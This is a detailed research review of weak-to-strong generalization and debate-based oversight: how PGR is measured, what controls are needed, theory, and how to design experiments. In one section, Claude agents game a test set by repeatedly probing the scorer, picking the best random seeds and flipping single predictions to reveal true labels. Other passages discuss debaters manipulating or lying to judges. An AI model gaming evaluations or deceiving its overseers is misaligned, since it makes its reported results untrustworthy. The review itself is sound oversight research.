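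The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language benchmarks converted to binary questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning on weak labels | PGR with a better method |
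|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points higher |

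The better method differed by task. On the language benchmarks, a "confidence loss" made the student more likely to keep its own answers when they conflicted with the weak labels. In chess, each model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, up to the final student. For reward modelling, the models first trained on the conversations without the human preference labels.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting in these 2023 experiments, but that isn't guaranteed. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) trained DeepSeek models on two sets of maths problems. When the training answers left out the reasoning steps, the students did worse than their weak supervisors.

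### When prompting does as well

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 76%. The student has covered 16 of the 20 points, so PGR is 80%. But if the strong model already scores 75% when prompted with the questions, before any training on the weak labels, those labels added only one point. With 75% as the baseline instead of 60%, the student has covered one of five points, and PGR falls to 20%.

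Several controls can help to find out what the labels added:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting, with only a description of the task | What the strong model can do before it sees any labels |
| Few-shot prompting, with a handful of labelled examples | Whether a few labels can replace training |
| Few-shot prompting with random labels | Whether seeing the format of the task is enough |
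| Training on the strong model's own labels | Whether training helps without a supervisor |
| Unsupervised elicitation, which searches for a coherent set of labels | How much more a better method can draw out without a supervisor |
| True labels, randomly corrupted to match the weak model's accuracy | Whether it matters which labels are wrong |

Burns and colleagues ran the first two on seven of the language benchmarks. Prompting worked badly for most model sizes but much better for the largest. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning on true labels. When the examples had weak labels, the largest students matched or beat plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss usually did better than prompting. Burns and colleagues conclude that the largest models' knowledge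 of many of these tasks was fairly easy to elicit.

In chess, fine-tuning on labels from a much weaker model sometimes made the student less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. The pretraining data included games between strong players, so the large models could already find many good moves. PGR can hide this drop, because it is positive whenever the student scores higher than its supervisor, even if the student scored higher still before fine-tuning.

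Later work hasn't always included these controls. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists as baselines several ways of fine-tuning on weak labels, along with the weak and ceiling scores. But it also offers a more direct test of the strong model's knowledge, a classifier that predicts whether the model knows the answer to a given question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An experimenter could use its predictions to check whether a student improved mainly on questions it could already answer.

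### Labels from the strong model itself

The confidence loss already relies heavily on the student's own answers. For each example, it trains the student towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weight α on the student's own answer starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. After that, three-quarters of the largest students' training target is their own answer, rounded to true or false. This method produced the PGR of nearly 80%. Measuring how much the weak labels contributed would also require training the student on its own labels alone, which Burns and colleagues did not do.

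In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models without outside labels. Their algorithm starts with eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time. It looks for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it removes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

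| Task (Llama 3.1 models) | Zero-shot | Trained on own labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (labels from human raters) |

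Zero-shot prompting badly underestimated what these models knew. The maths model was at chance when prompted, but training it on its own labels brought its accuracy within about a point of what training on true labels achieved. If training on weak labels had brought that model to 76%, that would have been a 28-point gain over zero-shot prompting but no gain over training on the model's own labels.

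To test whether these tasks simply tolerate noisy labels, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted the true labels until they were exactly as accurate as the model's own. Prompts containing the model's own labels still gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's labels, even the wrong ones, fit its understanding of the task more closely. Completely random feedback can also appear to work. They mention earlier research in which random rewards raised the benchmark scores of Qwen models but not Llama models, and they attribute the Qwen gains to leaked test data.

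A model needs outside labels when it can't infer what its supervisor wants. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing about poetry in general would lead a model to that preference. Human labels also helped on less artificial tasks. A reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average with 5,000 high-quality human comparisons than with its own labels.

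Weak human labels can also fail to draw out what a model knows. Another test asked which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five people labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Prompting the model with their labels left much of its ability unused. It reached about 80% accuracy when prompted with its own labels, the same as with true labels.

However, tests of unsupervised methods may be too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that the usual datasets contain about as many true as false examples and have no feature that stands out more than truth. When they changed these conditions, none of the methods they tried worked reliably. For example, when the task was to classify political statements by whether they were factually correct, most methods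 sorted them by political leaning instead.

Even if the self-label control shows that weak labels add nothing on a clean benchmark, they might still help elsewhere. On a clean benchmark, the strong model's own labels may do as well as weak labels because truth is already the most obvious way to sort the examples. On messier data, a weak supervisor could show the model which distinction matters, even if many of its labels are wrong.

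### Errors that are easy to avoid copying

A student can also beat its supervisor by failing to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong at random. No rule can predict which ones, so the best way to match the labels is to give the true answer, which agrees with them 70% of the time. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a student that learns the pattern can match the labels better, but it becomes less accurate.

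Burns and colleagues tested both extremes by training simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the SciQ questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could imitate it perfectly. The student gained little accuracy over its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels randomly corrupted to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

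This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' test, in which randomly corrupted labels did worse, but that test compared them with the strong model's own labels, whose mistakes may fit what the model already believes. Burns and colleagues compared them with the mistakes of a weaker model. Weak labels therefore have a harder time outperforming randomly corrupted labels than self-generated labels do.

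Real weak models fall between the two extremes. Large students were poor at copying them, and the larger the student, the less often it repeated its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be much easier to copy, because future models will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and will be good at predicting what people would say. A model trained on human labels might then learn to give the answer a person would give, even when that answer is wrong.

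"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case of easy imitation by adding the weak label to each prompt as the questioner's opinion, so that the student could copy it directly. Performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to roughly 5% with the confidence loss, although the last figure varied widely between tasks. Copying is easier here than in training on human labels, since nobody would write the supervisor's verdict into the question, but the test shows how much the main results depend on imitation being difficult.

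### Tasks seen in pretraining, and images without labels

The other main problem, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the pretraining data very likely contained science questions similar to those in SciQ, along with people's answers. Pretraining data won't contain examples of people doing things that only a superhuman model can do. A model might pick up such abilities indirectly, and they could be harder to draw out than ones it has seen demonstrated.

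They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has already seen. If so, a high zero-shot score shows that the weak labels contributed little in the current experiment, but prompting could work much worse on unfamiliar tasks, where the labels might contribute more.

To rule out leaked labels, Burns and colleagues turned to image classification. The students were DINO models, which learn from images without labels and so had never seen a classification task. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. They kept the students' internal representations fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset.

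| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling with true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This answers the leakage objection well. The students had no class names and nobody could have prompted them for an answer, so the weak labels had to supply the link between images and categories. The students were still more accurate than their supervisor, which was wrong more than 40% of the time.

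The AlexNet experiment doesn't show how much leakage inflated the language results. It also doesn't address the imitation problem, because AlexNet's mistakes are not human mistakes. And because people can recognise objects themselves, it is not a close test of drawing out knowledge that no person could check.

Contamination is hard to rule out for language models. Wen and colleagues, who couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data, argue that it is less of a worry because the models' zero-shot scores were close to chance. But a low zero-shot score is poor evidence that a model hasn't seen the material, since in their own results a model that scored 48% when prompted reached 77% using labels it generated itself. Their better evidence comes from a Claude assistant they trained on production data that was not in its pretraining set.

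### Ceilings and answer keys

A ceiling set too low also inflates PGR. In the invented example, suppose that better training on true labels would have brought the strong model to 90% instead of 80%. The student's 76% would then give a PGR of 53% instead of 80%.

On a subset of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues got an average of 72% when they trained only a linear classifier on true labels, and 82% when they fine-tuned the whole model. The image experiment used linear classifiers throughout, so its PGRs are measured against what a linear classifier can extract, and full fine-tuning might have given a higher ceiling. In reward modelling, the extra training on conversations improved the ceiling as well as the student, so Burns and colleagues measured the gain against the improved ceiling.

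True labels can also affect results through the choice of when to stop training. Students often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues stopped when students best matched the weak labels on held-out examples, which a real supervisor could do. Stopping at the best point according to the true labels would have raised PGR by another 10 points. Burns and colleagues used true labels many times while developing their methods, but tuned settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 benchmarks.

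The risk is much greater when a system can test thousands of variations. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better training methods. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chat answer people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on weak labels and unsupervised elicitation, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

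The agents had no answer key, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, picked the one that scored best and used that model to train the next. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. The 0.97 result therefore can't be compared directly with scores from researchers who see the test set once.

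The agents' best method also worked on maths and programming tasks they hadn't used to develop it, so they did find something real. A second method worked on maths but failed on programming. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which were much worse for programs. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, combined the weak labels with the strong model's prompted preferences. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the prompted preferences being too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for them would help.

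The methods stopped working when the strong model's own answers were poor, even though the weak labels were still there. Their apparent success in using weak supervision evidently came partly from making better use of answers the strong model could already give.

### Two theories of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's advantage over its supervisor is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor's labels. All three quantities below are average squared differences:

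student's error ≤ weak model's error − student's disagreement with the weak labels

If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from the weak labels by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. A student that copies the weak labels perfectly gains nothing. A supervisor can measure this disagreement without true labels, so the theorem could help them estimate the gain in advance.

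The proof is geometric. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so any blend of two of them is also in the set. Training picks the function in the set closest to the weak model. If the true answer is also in the set, that function must be closer to the truth than the weak model is, much as either leg of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the hypotenuse.

The theorem assumes that the strong model's representation can already express the true answer, and that training only adjusts a simple final layer to minimise squared error. Charikar and colleagues relax the first assumption, but the guarantee weakens as the representation gets worse. The theorem takes the strong model's prior knowledge as given and shows how weak labels can draw on it. It compares the strong model with the weak model, so it leaves open whether prompting would have worked as well.

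Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study where that knowledge comes from. In their model, a task amounts to finding one correct direction in a space with very many dimensions. A randomly initialised model starts almost at right angles to it and, with a realistic number of examples, can't find it even with true labels. Pretraining is a head start that places the model close to the correct direction. From there, if D is the remaining distance to the truth,

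pull towards the truth ≥ μ × D² − φ × D

Here μ is the strength of the pull from the task, and φ is the limit on how far the weak labels can push the student off course. The right-hand side is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first, then stalls at a distance set by its supervisor's bias. Experimenters see a similar rise and stall in training.

The conclusion that pretraining is essential depends on several assumptions. The data must follow a bell-curve distribution with one dominant direction, which represents the main concept learned in pretraining and must be sufficiently aligned with the task. The weak supervisor must be clearly better than chance. Yao and colleagues also choose a type of task that a model can't learn from scratch under these conditions, so the need for a head start is partly built in. They acknowledge that other theories allow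 weak-to-strong gains without pretraining. Their proof guarantees success only if the model starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, although simulations worked from as far as 50 degrees.

They also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to surpass their weak supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. This is good evidence that pretraining matters in real models. It doesn't show how much the weak labels add, because a model's prompted answers also improve during pretraining. Plotting each checkpoint's zero-shot or self-label score next to its weak-to-strong score would show whether the two rise together.

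### Debate as a source of better labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the strong model to improve its own supervisor. They had two copies of Qwen-14B debate each question for three turns, added the transcripts to the questions, and trained the smaller Qwen-7B on the combined text with true labels. They trained four of these weak models, each with different debates, and averaged their predictions to produce the weak labels. They then fine-tuned Qwen-14B on those labels.

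The table gives the final accuracy of the strong student on three benchmarks.

| Source of the student's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model without transcripts | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| Weak supervision with consultancy transcripts | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| One weak model with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four weak models, all with the same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
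| Four weak models, each with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| True labels (ceiling) | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

The full method raised PGR from 44% to 76% on SciQ, from 51% to 69% on BoolQ and from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA. The gaps were small, so the student gained only 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy over plain weak labels, and the published tables give no margins of error. A fourth benchmark, on human preferences, is uninformative because the ceiling was only 50.8% on a two-way choice. PGR there doubled from 35% to 70% when accuracy rose from 49.5% to 50.2%.

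Giving a single weak model one set of debates accounted for 0.2 points of the gain on each benchmark. Training four models on the same debates added at most 0.1. The remaining 0.4 to 0.8 points, most of the total, appeared only when each weak model had its own debates. Lang and colleagues attribute the success to this diversity of debates.

Different debates give the supervisors variety, but they also contain four times as much text from the strong model. Four independent explanations with no opponent, or four sets of any other varied training material, might have worked as well, but Lang and colleagues tested neither. They also didn't test an ensemble of weak models trained without transcripts, so even the small gain from averaging may not come from debate.

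The consultancy comparison doesn't clearly separate the effect of debate from that of the strong model's knowledge. Consultancy transcripts, each with one argument from a single copy of Qwen-14B, did not help. But this was assigned consultancy, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is a weak baseline, and the consultant had one turn where the debaters had three. They also don't specify whether the consultancy version averaged four weak models. If it did, the full debate method leads by 0.5 to 1.1 points. If it used one, the matching comparison is with the single weak model that read debates, which leads by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

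The strong model's knowledge could have entered the labels through the debates. Qwen-14B wrote the arguments, Qwen-7B learned from true labels which arguments to believe, and Qwen-14B then trained on the verdicts. The student was therefore learning partly from its own arguments, filtered by Qwen-7B. The nearest thing to a self-label control is the confidence loss, which also reinforces the student's own answers. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on SciQ and CosmosQA and slightly better on BoolQ, which suggests that reinforcing those answers isn't enough. But Lang and colleagues note that the two models are close in size, which may limit how much this loss helps. The experiment doesn't include a zero-shot or few-shot score for Qwen-14B, which would help show what it knew beforehand, particularly on SciQ, where Burns and colleagues thought leakage was likely.

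The lower reference is also a problem. Lang and colleagues calculated PGR from the accuracy of a weak model that had never seen a debate (90.0% on SciQ), and they don't report how accurate the debate-trained supervisors were. The student scored 92.6%. If its supervisors did too, the student only matched them, and the whole improvement came from better labels. If they scored 91%, the student outdid them by 1.6 points.

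## Which control conditions would separate these causes?

Most of the disputed gains come from comparisons that changed two or three things at once, as in Lang and colleagues' debates. A better experiment would add one factor at a time. None of the main debate studies does this throughout, though nearly all the necessary conditions have appeared in at least one study.

### Eight conditions

Suppose each question is about a long text and has two possible answers. The strong model reads the text, chooses an answer and writes a 300-word case for it. The experimenters save both and reuse them in every later condition. The judge always chooses between the same two answers, and sees the text only in the second condition.

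| Condition | What changes from the row above | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | (starting point) | |
| Judge with the source | The judge gets the text | Access to the text |
| Strong model alone | The strong model answers from the same text | Ability |
| Always accept the strong model's answer | Nothing that affects accuracy | Nothing, but it sets the score that supervision has to beat |
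| Open consultancy | The judge reads the model's case and may reject its answer | The judge's own scrutiny |
| Double consultancy | A second copy argues for the other answer without seeing the first case | Hearing the other side |
| One critique | The second copy reads the first case before arguing against it | Replying to a specific argument |
| Full debate | Both copies reply again | Further exchange |

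The always-accept rule doesn't require a separate test, but the design should include it because open consultancy can score lower, as Recchia and colleagues found with human participants.

The double consultancy step adds an opposing case but also doubles what the judge reads, so the experiment needs a second version of open consultancy with a 600-word case. In the critique step, the critic should at first oppose every answer, as the second consultant does. The critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could agree with the proposed answer, but replacing the second consultant with a critic that can choose its side would change both what the second copy has read and how it gets its side. A further version can then let the critic agree, which is closer to how people would use one.

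Quotations are still mixed in with the arguments. To separate them, the experimenters can run the last four conditions twice, once with the text hidden from the judge and once with it visible. Then

gain that depends on hiding the text = (debate − judge alone, text hidden) − (debate − judge alone, text visible)

If debate raises accuracy from 50% to 75% when the text is hidden from the judge, but only from 85% to 88% when the judge can read it, 22 of the 25 points depend on hiding the text. The comparison works only if the questions are hard enough that a judge with the text still makes many mistakes.

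### What to hold fixed and what to vary

The most important control is to use the same initial answers in every condition. If each condition generates new ones, a protocol can win because the strong model happened to answer better that time. Elasky and colleagues reused answers across matched conditions and kept the sampling temperature and retry policy fixed. They also compared only the questions completed in every condition. Otherwise, a protocol could score higher by failing to finish the hardest problems.

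The judge's prompt should stay the same too, but a single prompt can suit one protocol better than another. It is safer to test at least two prompts, chosen on questions outside the test set, and report the results for each.

The words the judge reads and the tokens generated need separate limits. In this design, double consultancy and one critique each give the judge 600 words. Full debate is longer because it adds replies. If full debate wins, a further control is needed, and a single critique as long as the extra speeches would show whether the additional words were responsible. Unused tokens can go to extra votes by the judge.

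Experimenters should vary judge strength from clearly too weak to as strong as the critic. They can do this with fairly little effort by showing saved transcripts to new judges.

### Choosing a score

A judge who never objects can score higher on accuracy than one who does. Suppose the strong model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges review the same answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
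|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Lenient | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% | 0.71 |
| Strict | 62 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 79% | 0.74 |

The strict judge is less accurate than no supervision, although it catches 17 of the 20 mistakes, but it ranks first by macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Each F1 score is 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of correct verdicts on that kind of answer and e is the total number of wrong verdicts on both kinds.

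Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the strong model is right. If the model were right 95% of the time and the lenient judge kept the same error rates, its macro-F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.61. This doesn't matter when comparing protocols on the same answers, but it makes comparisons across tasks or models unreliable. The judge's error rates on right and wrong answers don't have this problem, and readers who also know the strong model's accuracy can calculate the other scores from them.

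### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target, because a judge could have scored over 90% on a sample of school maths problems just by believing Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They propose to measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

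agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) and p(false) are the probabilities that the judge gives the true or the false answer after an agent argues for it. They come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the agent, both are 1 and the difference is 0, which is correct because the agent does just as well by lying.

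The same paper includes a simple model of how an agent would respond:

chance of arguing for the truth = e^(difference/β) / (1 + e^(difference/β))

A smaller β means the agent pursues its score more single-mindedly. With a difference of 0.29, an agent argues for the truth 57% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 0.1. A small incentive, whether it favours truth or falsehood, could therefore have a large effect on a strongly optimised model.

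Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The speakers were DeepSeek-V3 and two Claude 3.5 models, and each Claude model argued with and without a calculator. The judge had no calculator. The team replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score from −2 to 2 to avoid infinite values.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Judge's average probability for the right answer |
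|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The last column is converted from the scores. The published quadratic formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). If agents argue for each side equally often, this equals four times the judge's average probability for the right answer, minus 2. The quadratic version therefore ranks protocols exactly as the older measure, that average, does in ordinary assigned consultancy and debate. The logarithmic version can rank them differently. The conversion also shows that debate's lead over the judge alone was only 3 to 5 points on 100 questions.

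Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute consultancy's poor result to the judge's questions, which they think gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. But the prompts also differed. The consultants' prompt said it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while speakers who gave a single argument got the debaters' prompt, which mentioned an opponent. A fair test of the questions would have given consultants and single-argument speakers the same prompt.

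The measure also relies on models that are told to lie, and a model trained to deceive might lie better, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average, since a protocol with a good average could still reward a rare, disastrous lie.

Experiments that use the agent score difference still need control conditions, because if debaters can quote a text the judge can't see, their quotations will raise the score just as they raise accuracy. The main advantage of this measure is that it doesn't depend on how often today's models choose the right side. Like assigned consultancy, it is less useful for deciding whether to adopt a protocol with a particular model.

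### Which studies included which controls?

All the studies below tested some form of debate. There is no column for the always-accept rule because its score is the strong model's own accuracy.

| Study | Judge alone | Judge with source | Strong model alone | Open consultancy | Both sides, no replies | One critique | Judges of different strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
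| Michael and colleagues | Partly | Estimated | No | No | No | No | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Models only | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Yes | Nothing hidden | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes | Nothing hidden | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
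| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Yes | Nothing hidden | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries count partial matches. Michael and colleagues recorded the judge's probabilities before each debate but had no separate unaided condition. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judge with the source also counts as the strong model alone, because it was the same model as the debaters. That study and Kenton and colleagues' study count as having both sides without replies because they ran one-round debates, in which neither debater has seen the other's case. Elasky and colleagues had two independent consultants, but both could defend the same answer.

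Kenton and colleagues come closest to the full design for tasks where the text is hidden from the judge, and Elasky and colleagues for tasks where the judge sees everything. None of the studies in the table with human judges included open consultancy, so they can't show whether debate helps people more than asking a model for its best answer and reasons.

### How many questions?

Suppose one protocol gives 75% accuracy and another 80%. The usual requirement is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) at the 5% significance level. If every judgment is independent, each condition needs

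n ≈ 7.85 × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20] / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, uses this kind of approximation.

Putting the same questions through both protocols can reduce that number considerably. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question, and the same method works for two protocols. What matters is D, the share of questions that one protocol gets right and the other gets wrong. For a difference of d in accuracy,

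n ≈ 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

If the protocols' results are unrelated, D is 35% in this example and the test again needs about 1,100 questions. If the second protocol corrects 10% of the first's verdicts and makes 5% wrong that were right, D is 15% and the test needs about 460. With the same D and 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each task, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. Pooling several tasks helps, but the result is then an average over tasks on which debate may work differently.

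Khan and colleagues' main human test had only 47 questions. Its 953 judgments covered four conditions (debate and consultancy, each with and without a human judge taking part in the exchange). That is about 240 judgments per condition, or five people per question. Detecting their 10-point gap, between 78% and 88%, would take about 220 independent judgments per condition, so the test looks just large enough.

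But five judgments of the same question are not independent. A question that is hard for one person is probably hard for the next, and a transcript in which the honest debater chose a poor quotation will mislead many of its readers. If m people judge each question and r is the correlation between their verdicts,

effective number of judgments = total judgments / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With five people per question, a correlation of 0.2 between judgments of the same question reduces 240 judgments to the equivalent of about 133 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 80. If everyone always agreed, they would be worth only 47, one for each question. Comparing protocols on the same questions makes up for some of this loss.

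Adding questions is harder than adding judges. Khan and colleagues' judges could not see the same story twice, and after filtering, only 200 questions remained for all of their human experiments. A 5-point gap between protocols would be hard to detect with human judges on this dataset.

Model judges have the same problem. Asking a model the same question ten times averages out some of its randomness but doesn't show how the protocol works on other questions. Questions about the same story can also be related. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they drew several questions from some stories and debated some questions more than once, although their main tests treated the debates as independent.

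The remedy is to resample whole questions, or whole stories, with all their judgments attached. Elasky and colleagues did this 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new set of problems from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between protocols. They used the range covering the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error. Ignoring this grouping can seriously understate the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation methods report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct margin of error is twice as wide as the published one.

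Comparing many conditions also raises the chance of a false positive. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, but only six of the neighbouring comparisons need a test, because the always-accept rule has the same accuracy as the strong model. The experimenters should name those six in advance. Under Holm's correction, the smallest of the six p-values must fall below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008. A comparison that must meet that threshold needs roughly 1,700 judgments per condition instead of 1,100.

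### What to keep when money is short

Adding questions is usually more useful than judging the same ones repeatedly. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so Khan and colleagues had model judges read every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy, and concluded that randomising the order, which costs less, is enough.

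The first conditions to keep are the judge alone, the strong model alone, open consultancy and one critique. The strong model's score is also the score a judge would get by always accepting its answer. If the source text is hidden from the judge, the experiment also needs a condition in which the judge can read it and one in which the judge sees only quotations from it. Double consultancy can wait until a critique has beaten open consultancy, because double consultancy is meant to explain that gain.

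Full debate takes the most resources of any condition, and it is the easiest to drop because replies added little in Elasky and colleagues' study. Researchers who want to study replies, or to train models through debate, will still need it.

A small pilot may save the most money, because it can check Elasky and colleagues' two conditions for a useful critic before the main test. A pilot of 100 questions can show that a critic is no better than chance or that a judge repeats whatever it reads, though it is too small to measure a 5-point gain. If it shows either problem, a test with 1,000 questions would probably find no benefit from the critic, and the money would be better spent on a different pair of models.
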